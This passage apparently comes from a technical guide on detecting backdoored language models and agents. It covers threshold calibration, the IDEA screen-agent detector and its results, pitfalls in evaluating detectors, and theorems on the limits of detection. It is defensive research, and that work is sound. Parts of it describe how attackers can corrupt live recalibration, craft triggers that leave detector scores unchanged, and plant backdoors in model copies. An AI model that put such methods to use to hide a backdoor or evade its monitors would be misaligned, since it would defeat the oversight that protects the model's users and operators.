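The class-based version performed better on clean data, but contamination hurt its performance more, perhaps because pictures with the same trigger concentrate in one class. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference, even at 5%. These figures measure only how much contamination worsens the ranking of inputs. If the company's calibration set also contained the trigger, the threshold would be higher and the detector would miss more triggered inputs.

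### Recalibrating on live traffic

Checking new calibration inputs by hand takes time, so a company may be tempted to recalibrate automatically. Keenan and colleagues mention that their detector could set its threshold from running statistics of live scores. Anyone who can send inputs could then influence the threshold.

Suppose the company recalibrates every night on 1,000 of the day's 10,000 inputs, chosen at random. If 300 of the 10,000 contain a trigger, about 30 will enter the calibration set. Under the same assumptions as before, the detector catches 75% of triggered inputs that day but only 32% the next. The company sees more than 200 extra alarms on the first day and very few false alarms on the second, so it may conclude the problem is gone.

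This can happen without an attacker sending anything. If the trigger is a politician's name, it could appear in 3% of messages during an election, and automatic recalibration would make the detector treat those messages as normal.

Leaving every input that raised an alarm out of the calibration set doesn't solve the problem. Triggered inputs that the detector missed stay in, while the highest-scoring clean inputs drop out. Each recalibration then makes the detector flag another 1% of clean inputs, and the false-positive rate climbs from 1% to nearly 5% after four rounds.

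The company should keep its original checked inputs for comparison and add recent ones only after someone has read those with high scores. It should also limit how many come from any one customer. If the new threshold is much higher than the old one, the company should find out why before using it.

### Reviewing alarms in batches

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls the expected share of alarms that are false the false discovery rate. A team that reviews alarms in batches can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure from the previous section to keep this rate at or below a target q:

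1. Compute a conformal p-value for each of the m inputs in the batch and sort them from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest r for which the rth-lowest p-value is at most qr/m.
3. Flag the r inputs with the lowest p-values, or none if no r qualifies.

Suppose the company suspects one customer and tests 100 of that customer's messages with q at 10%. The limits for the four lowest p-values are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4%. If the two lowest p-values are just under 0.1%, the next two are 0.2% and 0.9%, and all the others are above their limits, the procedure flags three messages.

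With 1,000 calibration inputs, the procedure can flag a single message in a batch this small, but not in a batch of 10,000. However, splitting the day's inputs into 100 small batches creates more chances for false alarms. In a batch with no triggers, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate is the chance of flagging anything. If each clean batch has up to a 10% chance of a false alarm, about ten batches a day could have one.

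The target false discovery rate is also only an average, so a rate of 10% could mean that every alarm is real on nine days and false on the tenth. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) instead bounds the actual share of false alarms in a batch.

The target also holds only on average over calibration sets, so Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values to provide a guarantee for the specific set the company uses. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, one of their adjustments raises the lowest possible p-value from 0.1% to 0.46%. The company could then flag either none of the customer's 100 messages or at least five.

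### What to do with an alarm

The company should run the detector before a customer sees the answer or an agent acts, and withhold the output until someone has checked it. *IDEA* finishes its check before the agent acts, and a step it flags takes about twice as long as usual.

About 99% of withheld answers would be to ordinary customers, so refusing to answer would mainly hurt them. The company could instead send the question to an unrelated model and use that model's answer in the meantime. Two fine-tuned versions of the same public model may share a backdoor, so they don't count as unrelated. Even models from different developers may have been trained on the same poisoned web pages.

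Asking the same model again does not help, because the trigger is still in the input and the backdoor is still in the weights. If a backdoor works on 98% of attempts, a majority vote over three answers will give the attacker's choice 99.9% of the time. For this reason, *IDEA* passes flagged steps to a person. Asking the model to judge itself did not work well either. When the researchers asked backdoored agents whether the screen or the proposed action looked suspicious, the agents caught 48% of triggered steps for a backdoor with a pop-up banner, but less than 3% for each of the other four backdoors.

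The person who reviews the alarm needs the full input, the withheld output and any clue about what caused the alarm. *IDEA* provides such a clue by pointing to a region of the screen. The centre of that region was inside the trigger in 86% to 99% of correct alarms for three backdoors, but in only 49% for a fourth.

An alarm can be correct even when the output is harmless. One of the backdoored agents failed to type exactly what the attacker wanted on 142 triggered steps, and *IDEA* flagged all of them. A harmful output does not prove that the model has a backdoor, because a clean agent may also follow a malicious pop-up. Running the same input on an unrelated model can help to distinguish a backdoor from a manipulative input. If that model also misbehaves, the input is probably manipulative.

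The company should save the exact input as evidence, along with the model's weights, the system prompt, the decoding settings and the date the system passed to the model. It can then rerun the case on an isolated machine, remove parts of the input until the misbehaviour stops, and add the suspected trigger to unrelated inputs.

If the suspected trigger repeatedly causes the same misbehaviour, the company should withdraw the model from every service that uses it. Blocking only that trigger would not be enough, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often work too. The model may also have another backdoor. Keenan and colleagues trained a language model to have two backdoors, each with its own trigger and output.

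## Measuring how many triggered inputs a detector catches

The company now has a detector, a threshold and a good idea of how many false alarms to expect. It still doesn't know how many triggered inputs the detector would catch, and testing more clean inputs won't help. Two versions of its model could process every clean input identically but contain different backdoors. The detector would give each clean input the same score in both versions, so the threshold and false-positive rate would be the same too. Yet the detector could catch every triggered input in one version and none in the other.

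To measure a detection rate, the company needs inputs that it knows will trigger a backdoor. It can get them by planting its own backdoors in copies of the model.

### Planting test backdoors

1. Copy the downloaded model several times, and choose a different trigger and misbehaviour for each copy.
2. Fine-tune each copy on ordinary examples mixed with triggered ones. Fine-tune one more copy on the ordinary examples alone, as a clean control.
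3. Check that each backdoor works and that each copy still does its normal job.
4. Fit the detector to each copy and set its threshold from clean inputs, exactly as for the real model.
5. Run the detector on new clean inputs and on triggered ones, and count the alarms.

The third step matters because backdoors often fail to work. Hughes and colleagues tried to plant backdoors that make a model's tone negative. The strongest ones worked on 71% to 85% of triggered prompts in four of their models, but on only 5% and 8% in the other two. When a trigger has no effect, a detector that raises no alarm has not missed anything.

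A company that uses a model through an API usually can't plant a backdoor in it. The company could run the test on a similar open model, but a detector's results often change from one model to another.

The test measures the detection rate only for the planted backdoors. If the detector catches 970 of 1,000 inputs containing one backdoor's trigger, its true rate for that backdoor is probably between 96% and 98%. The relevant sample size for predicting how it will do on a new backdoor is the number of backdoors tested. If a detector does well on five backdoors drawn at random from a large collection, we can be about 95% confident only that it fails on no more than 45% of the collection (0.55⁵ is about 0.05). Even that limit may not hold for real attacks, because attackers don't choose backdoors at random.

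No set of test backdoors can cover everything an attacker might do. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) makes this point about image classifiers, where an attacker can choose which classes a trigger affects and which label each one gets. With ten classes, one trigger allows about ten billion combinations.

How the attacker trains the backdoor also affects whether a detector finds it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested three model scans on small text classifiers. Training the backdoor much harder than usual made it more difficult to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons, and so did training it only just enough to work. In one case, detection fell from 100% to zero. The company should therefore vary the training of its test backdoors as well as their triggers. Hughes and colleagues add that the most dangerous triggers are probably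 situations the model recognises rather than words, and that these are harder to imitate.

### A detector for agents that operate a screen

*IDEA*, published in November 2026, is a useful example of such a test. Its detector protects agents that receive an instruction and a screenshot and respond with a step, which is either a click or some typed text.

On a clean step, the instruction determines what the agent does. If a trigger on the screen controls the agent instead, changing the instruction should affect the agent less than usual, or removing the trigger should affect it more than usual. The detector makes each change separately and measures how far it moves the 2,048 activations from which the agent produces its action, relative to how much those activations vary on clean steps.

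The detector changes the instruction by naming up to four other elements on the screen, for example "Click on the 'Settings' element". It keeps a new instruction only if the agent is at least as likely to click the named element as it was before the change. It then takes the median movement.

To remove a possible trigger, the detector selects up to four regions of the screen that seem to influence the action most. It blurs them one at a time and takes the largest resulting movement.

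These checks take longer than the step itself, so they don't run on most steps. A gate computes the Mahalanobis distance of each step's activations from the clean average, and the checks run only when that distance is above a threshold that about 5% of clean steps exceed. In the tests, 98% to 100% of triggered steps exceeded the threshold.

Unusual clean steps also tend to move further when the instruction or the screen changes, so the raw movements would be misleading. The detector instead compares each step with clean steps that are equally far from the average. It computes u, which is how much further than expected the activations move when a region is blurred, and v, which is how much less than expected they move when the instruction changes. Both are in standard deviations. The suspicion score is

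score = √(max(u, 0)² + max(v, 0)²)

For one step with an icon as the trigger, u was 4.40 and v was 5.54, giving a score of 7.07 against a threshold of 0.64. For another step, where the trigger was a faint pattern over the whole screen, u was 5.00 and v was −1.73. The negative v means the agent followed the changed instructions more readily than expected. The formula ignores negative values, so the score was still 5.00, whereas adding u and v would have given 3.27.

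The researchers divided their clean steps by app into four parts.

| Share of clean steps | Use |
|---|---|
| About 38% | Estimating the mean and covariance of the activations |
| About 20% | Setting the gate and learning how far clean steps normally move |
| About 19% | Setting the final threshold |
| About 23% | Measuring the false-positive rate |

They repeated the whole procedure with 20 random divisions.

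### Results on five planted backdoors

The researchers planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Before the tests, they required each backdoor to work on at least 80% of triggered steps and to lower the agent's success on clean steps by no more than two percentage points, and all five qualified. The table gives detection rates at a target false-positive rate of 1%, counting only steps on which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The last column gives the best result among TeCo, IBD-PSC and two tests that cover parts of the screen.

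| Trigger and action | IDEA | Mahalanobis distance alone | Best test that alters the input or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon in a corner; click a fixed point | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Pop-up banner; click it | 100.0% | 99.9% | 2.6% |
| Icon in a corner; type the attacker's text | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.5% |
| Icon in a random place; click it | 96.2% | 53.2% | 9.3% |
| Faint pattern over the whole screen; click a fixed point | 89.8% | 89.1% | 0.6% |

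The gate also uses the Mahalanobis distance, but here the threshold is stricter. The distance was enough for three of the backdoors. It caught only about half of the steps with the randomly placed icon, perhaps because clicking an icon is normal for the agent and leaves its activations close to the clean ones. Changing the instruction revealed these steps, and v alone caught 96.5% of them.

For the faint pattern, v alone caught only 17.8% of triggered inputs, because the attacker had trained the agent to keep obeying changed instructions. Blurring regions worked much better, and u alone caught 94.9%. The combined score did not meaningfully improve on the Mahalanobis distance for this backdoor.

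The tests in the last column did very badly, probably because most of them are meant for classifiers. STRIP, which the researchers tested separately, caught 93.7% of steps with the first backdoor but at most 16.9% with any other.

Most of this evidence comes from one small model. On UI-TARS, an agent with 7 billion parameters, *IDEA* caught 92.1% of steps with the corner icon, while the Mahalanobis distance caught all of them. The false-positive rate was 2.3%, well above the target, although the clean data in this test was less carefully separated.

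### The average split and the worst one

Over all 20 divisions of the clean data, the false-positive rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% for each of the five backdoored models. In the worst division, the detector flagged 7 of 298 clean steps, or 2.3%.

This gap can occur even when the calibration works, because the split-conformal guarantee limits only the average false-alarm rate. Each division set its threshold at the second- or third-highest of about 300 calibration scores, and that score varies a lot by chance. Even if all the steps were independent, a division would have a 3% to 9% chance of at least seven false alarms among 298 clean steps, so about one or two of 20 divisions should have such a result.

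The company will calibrate only once, so the worst division gives it a better idea of what could go wrong than the average does.

### Two models held back for a final test

The researchers chose the formula for the score after seeing the results on the five backdoors, so those results are not a blind test. Their earlier score, based on the ratio of the two movements, caught only 51.3% of steps with the faint pattern.

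Such choices can easily favour the backdoors already on hand. The researchers checked this by leaving out one backdoor at a time. When they left out the backdoor triggered by the faint pattern, the sum u + v did best on the other four, but it caught only 48.5% of steps with the faint pattern. A team that had never tried that pattern might well have chosen the sum.

The researchers therefore froze the final score, recorded a fingerprint of the code, and tested the score on two backdoored models they had not used during development. One was another copy of the 3B model, triggered by a pattern of random noise over the screen. The other was OS-Atlas, an agent with 7 billion parameters, triggered by the randomly placed icon.

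| Score | 3B model, noise pattern | 7B model, icon in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| IDEA | 97.5% | 88.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 99.8% | 30.1% |
| Movement from blurring alone | 98.5% | 11.6% |
| Earlier score | 22.8% | 94.8% |

On each model, at least one other score did better than this one, but every score that did better on one model did badly on the other. Avoiding a bad result on either model matters more to the company than ranking first on one, since it doesn't know which kind of backdoor it might face. Two models are still a small sample, and the randomly placed icon was not a new trigger.

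### Checking what sets off the alarm

A high detection rate doesn't show what the detector is responding to. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar icon would also have done well on most of these backdoors. *IDEA* includes three controls to rule out such explanations.

In one control, the researchers showed triggers to a clean model. A detector that responded only to a trigger's appearance would raise as many alarms on this model as on a backdoored one. The detector flagged between 0.8% and 1.2% of the clean model's steps with triggers, close to its false-positive rate on steps without them.

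This control also addresses a weakness in the main test. The triggered screenshots came from recorded tasks that the agents had seen in training, and the clean ones came from tasks they had not seen, so the detector might have responded to that difference. On the clean model, the detector's scores did not separate the two groups.

However, the researchers ran this control for only three of the five triggers, leaving out the pop-up banner. Clean agents sometimes click on pop-ups too, so without the control, a user can't tell how many of the alarms for the banner depend on the backdoor.

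Another control used triggered steps on which the backdoored agent failed to do exactly what the attacker wanted. A detector that recognised only the attacker's final action would miss these steps. Besides the typing failures mentioned earlier, the detector flagged 94% of the 92 failures with the randomly placed icon, but only about 55% of the 19 failures with the faint pattern. It therefore responds to the trigger's influence on the agent, even when the attack goes slightly wrong.

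The detector flags few triggered inputs when the trigger has little influence on the model. The first attempt at the noise-pattern test, described earlier, used unresized screenshots. The backdoor never worked, and the detector flagged 7.3% of the triggered steps. The researchers repeated the test once with the resizing restored, under rules they had written beforehand.

The remaining control tested whether planting a backdoor makes a model react strangely to anything unfamiliar on the screen, by giving backdoored models a trigger from a different backdoor. When the corner icon was on the screen of the model with the faint-pattern backdoor, the detector flagged only 0.8% of steps.

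The other two pairings were less informative because both backdoors used the same icon. The model trained to click the icon wherever it appeared also clicked it on 89.9% of steps when the icon came from the typed-text backdoor, and the detector correctly flagged 89.6%. The original scoring recorded no successful attacks because it checked whether the agent typed the attacker's text, not whether it clicked the icon. A company that runs this control should check what the model did before counting an alarm as false.

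### Reading other evaluations

The same test shows why a detection rate at a low false-positive rate is more useful than an AUROC. For the randomly placed icon, the Mahalanobis distance and *IDEA* had nearly equal AUROCs, 0.989 and 0.991. But at a target false-positive rate of 1%, the Mahalanobis distance caught 53.2% of triggered steps and *IDEA* caught 96.2%.

An AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% can contribute at most 0.01. If a paper reports only an AUROC of A, the detection rate at a false-positive rate of f is certain to be at least

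1 − (1 − A)/f

A detector with an AUROC of 0.996 must catch at least 60% of triggered inputs at a false-positive rate of 1%, but one with an AUROC of 0.99 or less might catch none at that rate.

Related fields have the same problem. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) compares two ways to find poisoned training examples. The method with the higher AUROC (0.959 against 0.951) found roughly half as many poisoned examples as the other. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines jailbreak detectors. For one type of jailbreak, changing only the detector's reference examples made the detection rate vary from 0% to 100%, while the overall AUROC stayed fairly stable.

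The clean inputs in a test also need to resemble the ones the company receives. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that raised 12.2 false alarms for every real one when 2% of cases were attacks. The share of alarms that were real depended as much on which harmless cases the test included as on how rare the attacks were.

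An evaluation should include clean models too. If the company's model has no backdoor, every alarm is false and the detector only causes trouble. Pichler and colleagues complained that most studies leave out this case, and their complaint still holds. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most did not discuss it. When they applied 13 defences to image classifiers without a backdoor, average accuracy ranged from 4% to 82%, depending on the defence. Many of these defences change the model instead of raising alarms, but the results show how much a defence can harm a model that has no backdoor.

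A detector's worst result matters more than its average because an attacker can choose the trigger. The Mahalanobis distance caught an average of 88.4% of triggered steps across the five backdoors in *IDEA*. Adding five more backdoors as easy to detect as the corner icon would raise that average to 94%, but the detector would still miss nearly half of the steps with the randomly placed icon.

Published tests often rely on easy cases. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of very small images, and that the newest of the five attacks used most often dated from 2021. They also repeated one experiment ten times and found that the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single run can be misleading.

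Finally, a user should check whether the researchers fixed their design before the test. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) presents a model scan and sets each method's threshold to the value that gives the highest accuracy on the test models. A user cannot do this without knowing which models have backdoors. Choosing the threshold this way also inflates the accuracy of weak methods. A scan that gave random scores to ten clean and ten backdoored models would average about 62% accuracy with the best threshold, instead of 50%. The paper's appendix also reports results with a threshold set from clean models alone, which are the results a user should look for.

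TrojAI avoided this problem by keeping its test models secret. Teams submitted their detectors, and the testers ran them on these models, as Reese and colleagues describe.

Even a blind test provides little evidence of how well a detector works against an attacker who knows about it. Abad and colleagues found that such an attacker had been considered for only about 58% of the defences they reviewed. *IDEA* did not test its detector against an attacker who trains the agent to avoid high suspicion scores, and does not claim to resist one. Such an attacker would have to keep both movements normal while still controlling the agent. The company can try a version of this attack by training one of its test copies with a penalty for high suspicion scores, then counting how many triggered inputs the detector still catches.

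## Why no detector can promise to catch every backdoor

The company's limit on false alarms holds whatever backdoor its model contains, but its measured detection rate applies only to the backdoors it planted. Even a better detector could not guarantee that rate for other backdoors. Xian and colleagues acknowledge that their detector only tests whether an input looks clean, and that without assumptions about triggered inputs, nobody can prove how often the test will catch them.

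An attacker can design a trigger that passes a detector's test. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, a and b, which for clean inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the suspicion score is a² + b². A trigger that turns (a, b) into (√(a² + b²), 0) leaves every score unchanged.

At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector then catches 5% of triggered inputs, no better than flagging inputs at random. The model can still recognise the trigger, because b is almost never exactly 0 for a clean input. The company could add a test for b = 0, but an attacker who knew about that test would choose a different trigger.

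### A no-free-lunch theorem

Pichler and colleagues proved that this problem affects every detector meant to work against all attacks. They treat a model scan as a guessing problem in which a coin toss decides whether a model trains on N clean examples or on a set in which a fraction γ comes from a distribution the attacker chose. The detector receives the trained model and M additional clean examples, and has to tell which training set was used. A universal detector would need an error rate below the 50% of random guessing against every attack.

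They then consider detectors that receive more information than any real user has.

| What the detector receives | Lowest error it can guarantee if there are infinitely many possible examples |
|---|---|
| The model and M clean examples (the company's position) | 50% |
| The training data and M clean examples | 50% |
| The training data and the exact distribution of clean examples | 50% |
| The training data and the exact distributions of clean and poisoned examples | Low, if the distributions differ enough |

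Detection is at least as easy in each row as in the one above it, because anyone who has the training data can train the model, and anyone who knows the clean distribution can draw as many clean examples as they want. Pichler and colleagues therefore only had to prove that detection fails in the third row.

The analysis excludes attacks that are hard to detect merely because the poisoned data resembles clean data. It does this by limiting the overlap between the two distributions to a share β. If β is 0.001 and half the training data is poisoned, a detector that knows both distributions and sees a single training example is wrong about whether the training set is poisoned only about 25% of the time.

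A detector that knows only the clean distribution can guarantee an error rate of α only if

N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √(¼ ln²(2α) + (β|X| − 1) ln(1/(2α)))

where |X|, the alphabet size, is the number of possible examples. If |X| is infinite, no finite training set satisfies this for any α below 50%. For every detector, some combination of clean data and attack then makes it no better than guessing.

The formula for the bound does not include M, the number of clean examples. The bound would be the same if the company collected a billion clean inputs instead of 1,000, because it already applies to a detector that knows the clean distribution perfectly.

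The alphabet of digital data is finite but usually enormous. The table gives the bound for an error rate of 10% and an overlap of 0.001.

| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | About 2 million | At least 60 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | About 10¹³·⁵ | At least 230,000 |
| Adult (census records) | About 10²² | At least 3 billion |
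| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | About 10⁷³⁹⁸ | At least 10³⁶⁹⁷ |

Pichler and colleagues also prove that universal detection is possible when the alphabet, the set of possible examples, is small enough. Their method compares how often each example appears in the training data with how often it should. With ten possible examples and 10% of the data poisoned, about 26,500 training examples are enough for an error rate of 10%. For comparison, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures.

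### What the proof does and does not rule out

In the proof, clean examples are spread evenly over all possible examples. The attacker secretly lists 0.1% of the possible examples and draws every poisoned example from that list. Anyone with the list would soon notice the poisoning. To everyone else, each poisoned example looks like a random clean one, and the only clue is that some examples appear twice. If the list has a billion entries, repeats become likely only when the training set reaches about 40,000 examples, which is also the bound given by the formula.

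The proof also works when some examples are more likely than others, as long as no single example is common. Real photographs are distributed unevenly in this way, since most possible arrangements of pixels look like static. In the formula, one divided by the probability of the most common example then replaces the alphabet size, and for photographs this number is still huge.

A more serious objection is that the attack in the proof can be harmless. Pichler and colleagues define a backdoor by a difference between clean and poisoned data, and do not require the trained model to misbehave. If the clean data were real photographs, the attacker's secret list would contain ordinary photographs with correct labels, and a model trained on them would work normally. The theorem therefore does not by itself rule out a detector that catches every harmful backdoor.

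Their toy example shows that a harmful attack can escape a particular family of detectors. Clean points labeled 1 cluster around (1, 1), and those labeled −1 cluster around (−1, −1). The detector multiplies each point by its label, measures how far the result lies along a fixed direction, and tests whether these measurements follow the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the direction moves a point from (1, 1) to about (−1.7, 2.5) and changes its label to −1. The point's measurement stays at about 1.18. With a poisoning rate of 50% and only 150 training points, the attack changed the classifier's decision boundary, but the test gave a p-value of 0.24, too high to raise an alarm.

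### Testing single inputs

The company mostly wants to know whether a given input is triggered, and Pichler and colleagues extend their theorem to this case. The detector again has the training data and the exact clean distribution. The proof treats the new input as one more training example, so nearly the same bound applies. With an infinite alphabet, some attack lowers the detection rate to almost the false-positive rate on a clean model. In that case, a detector that flags 1% of clean inputs is guaranteed to catch only about 1% of triggered ones.

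Clean inputs become more useful if something restricts the attacker. Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs from an unfamiliar source after seeing only familiar ones. It is learnable if the error approaches the best possible value as the number of familiar samples grows. Pichler and colleagues prove that if it is learnable for the distributions an attacker might use, a detector with the training data and enough clean examples can do almost as well as one that also knows the poisoned distribution. The company has no training data, so it cannot use this result directly.

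Results on out-of-distribution detection for single inputs are closer to the detector's situation. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs is impossible in some settings and gives conditions that make it possible in others. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that it can be impossible even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide. It becomes possible if they are always more than some known distance τ apart. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a clean sample and flag the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as it gets more clean samples.

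The company wants this kind of guarantee, but the attacker controls how far triggered inputs are from clean ones. A faint pattern or a single changed word can leave a triggered input much closer to its clean original than most clean inputs are to each other. If the company set τ low enough to catch such triggers, its 1,000 clean inputs would cover very few new ones, so nearly every new clean input would raise a false alarm. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that learning is possible without a minimum distance if the two distributions never produce the same input and one of them is smooth enough, but the company cannot check these conditions for a trigger it has never seen.

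### A game the defender can win

A guarantee is also possible if the attacker cannot choose the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this case as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f that answers 0 or 1 to each input.
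2. Chance picks the trigger x*, a random input from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class as f, such as all networks of a certain design. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of random inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

The defender can examine the whole function and run it on more random inputs. A defence's confidence is the probability that it wins, so a confidence of ½ is no better than guessing.

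The trigger has to be random because otherwise the original and backdoored functions could swap roles. Suppose every function in the class is a payment filter that blocks exactly one account. If the attacker knew the trigger in advance, they could choose an original filter that blocks the trigger account and a backdoored one that blocks another account instead. In both cases, the defender would see a filter that blocks one random account, and a different account that it lets through, so they couldn't tell whether the filter was the original or the backdoored one. Unlike Pichler and colleagues' proof, this argument covers harmful backdoors.

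When the trigger is random, the defender's chances depend on ε and on the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of outputs. For example, functions that output 1 for every number above some cut-off and 0 for all others have a VC dimension of 1. They can give either output for a single number, but no cut-off gives 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger.

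Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors". Their proof gives the constants: some defence guarantees at least 1 − 15dε, and no defence can guarantee more than 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, as long as these values are above ½.

The upper limit comes from an attack on rare inputs. The attacker finds d inputs on which the class allows every combination of answers, gives d − 1 of them a probability of ε each, and chooses the original answers to these rare inputs at random. If one of them becomes the trigger, the attacker changes only the answer to that input. The changed function is as plausible as the original, so the defender can only guess.

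The defence uses learning and voting. Suppose d is 10 and ε is 1 in 10,000.

1. The defender runs the suspect function on 2,000 random inputs and records its answers.
2. From these answers alone, a learning algorithm predicts the answer to the input under test.
3. The defender repeats this about 2,000 times with new random inputs and takes a majority vote.
4. If the majority disagrees with the suspect function's own answer, the defender raises an alarm.

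Each batch of 2,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including one on which the backdoored function differs from the original. Most batches therefore show only the original behaviour, and from such a batch the best algorithm mispredicts the original answer at most 0.5% of the time. In the proof, these figures lead to a false-positive rate of at most 1% and a detection rate of about 98% or more, which gives a confidence of 98.5%. No defence could guarantee more than 99.96%.

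The defender knows this detection rate before seeing any triggered input. But if ε were 1 in 300, the proof would guarantee nothing better than guessing.

### Detection with limited computing time

The best known learning algorithm for this proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders that must finish in polynomial time. If a class of functions is efficiently learnable, the defender can use the fast learning algorithm in the same voting scheme, so the class is also efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough.

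Defence can also be easier than learning, for example with small decision trees. In a decision tree, an input passes through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose a tree has at most 100 leaves, each question concerns one bit of the input, and all inputs are equally likely. The defender raises an alarm whenever an input passes through 11 or more different questions to reach its leaf. A random input has at most a 1 in 2,048 chance of reaching any particular leaf that deep, so the false-positive rate is at most 100/2,048, or 4.9%.

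The rule catches triggers because a backdoored tree needs many tests to single out one input. If the original and backdoored trees both reached the trigger's leaf in ten tests or fewer, at least one input in 2²⁰, or about a million, would follow the same two paths as the trigger, and the trees would disagree on all of those inputs. If ε is smaller than that, the backdoored tree must use more than ten tests on the trigger whenever the original uses ten or fewer. The defence therefore catches at least 95% of triggers with a single run of the tree and no clean inputs.

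Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it examines how the function reached its answer. Mechanistic defences are harder to build for other functions. Thomas Read found a logical formula that gives the same answer as a much simpler one on every input except the trigger. Each step in the formula receives each possible combination of values on at least one in eight random inputs, so a detector that checked each step separately would find nothing unusual about the trigger.

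For general circuits, efficient defence is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker then changes the function's answer on the trigger alone and obfuscates the circuit, rewriting it so that nobody can find the change in polynomial time. No efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, although one with unlimited time would almost always win. Nobody yet knows whether shallow circuits can be defended efficiently.

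Neural networks can express essentially the same functions as circuits, so the result applies to them in principle. But the original function in this proof gives random-looking answers, so the theorem shows only that some networks are indefensible. It doesn't show that a useful traffic-sign classifier can hide a trigger in the same way.

Model scans face similar obstacles. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) shows that, under a hardness assumption, attackers can use cryptographic methods to hide a backdoor in an image network from anyone who inspects its weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that deciding whether a network has any trigger whose values come from a fixed list is harder, in the worst case, than certifying that small changes to an input cannot alter the network's answer. This result assumes a widely held belief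 in complexity theory but needs no cryptographic assumptions. As Wurm notes, such problems can still have easy cases, so a scan may work well on many real models.

### Why the two theories do not conflict

Pichler and colleagues conclude that universal detection is impossible, while Christiano and colleagues describe detectors that succeed. Their results differ mainly because they let the attacker choose different things.

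| | Pichler and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Part of the training data | The finished function, in any way its class allows |
| Who chooses the trigger | The attacker | Chance |
| Triggered inputs | Come from a very different distribution | Come from the clean distribution |
| Disagreement on clean inputs | No limit | At most a share ε |
| Complexity of the function | No limit | VC dimension d |
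| Best guarantee | Guessing, for an infinite alphabet | Confidence of 1 − Θ(dε) |

Under both theories, a defender can in general do no better than chance if the attacker can choose the trigger freely, as Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges. Limiting ε and d would not be enough to protect the defender, as the payment filters show. Their VC dimension is only 1, and the original and backdoored filters differ on just two accounts.

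The company's attacker does choose the trigger. Khilar chose "Quartz ledger:" rather than a random customer question, just as an attacker might choose a sticker on a stop sign rather than a random clean photograph. In this respect, the company's position is closer to the one Pichler and colleagues describe.

In another respect, the game is harder than the company's task, because the trigger is an ordinary clean input. The defender learns nothing from the input alone and must find all the evidence in the function. Many real triggers are odd enough to be noticed in the input itself. Voting might catch some of these too. Models trained on the suspect model's labels for ordinary photographs would probably still recognise a stop sign with a sticker on it, and their disagreement with the suspect model would flag the input. But the proof doesn't cover such inputs, because they come from outside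 the distribution the models learned from.

### How far the theorems apply to real networks

The voting defence's guarantee is too weak to help with a large network. According to the Alignment Research Center, a network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the proof guarantees a confidence above ½ only if the backdoor changes fewer than one clean answer in 240 billion. At 10,000 inputs a day, the company would wait about 66,000 years for one such change.

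Real backdoors activate on clean requests far more often. One of the agents in *SilentCall* made its malicious call on 0.30% of them. At that ε, the upper limit on confidence falls to ½ at a VC dimension of only about 335. For any class with a higher VC dimension, the defender can do no better than guess for some choice of functions and inputs.

The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that VC bounds are "notoriously weak" for neural networks, which learn from far fewer examples than the bounds suggest. The voting defence relies on learning, so it should work better in practice than the proof guarantees. The bigger problem for the company is that it would have to train many new models to test one input.

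Christiano and colleagues prove a slightly weaker guarantee for a method that could take less compute. It draws one random function whose outputs mostly match the suspect model's, then checks whether the two outputs match on the input being tested. They suggest approximating this draw by making small random changes to the suspect model's weights. Keenan and colleagues' detector, functional attribution, also makes small random changes to the weights, but it uses them differently and the guarantee does not apply to it.

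### Detectors that work against known attacks

Despite these theoretical limits, detectors do catch backdoors. *IDEA* caught between 90% and 100% of triggered steps for five different backdoors. Pichler and colleagues accept such results and say their theorem leaves room for detection in specific scenarios. For any detector there may be an attack that defeats it, but the attacker has to find that attack and may not know which detector the company uses.

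A detector is worth running, but its success against one attack is weak evidence that it will catch another. Xian and colleagues tested a simple detector that measures the straight-line distance between activations. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 1.00 for a patch trigger and 0.41 for a warping trigger.

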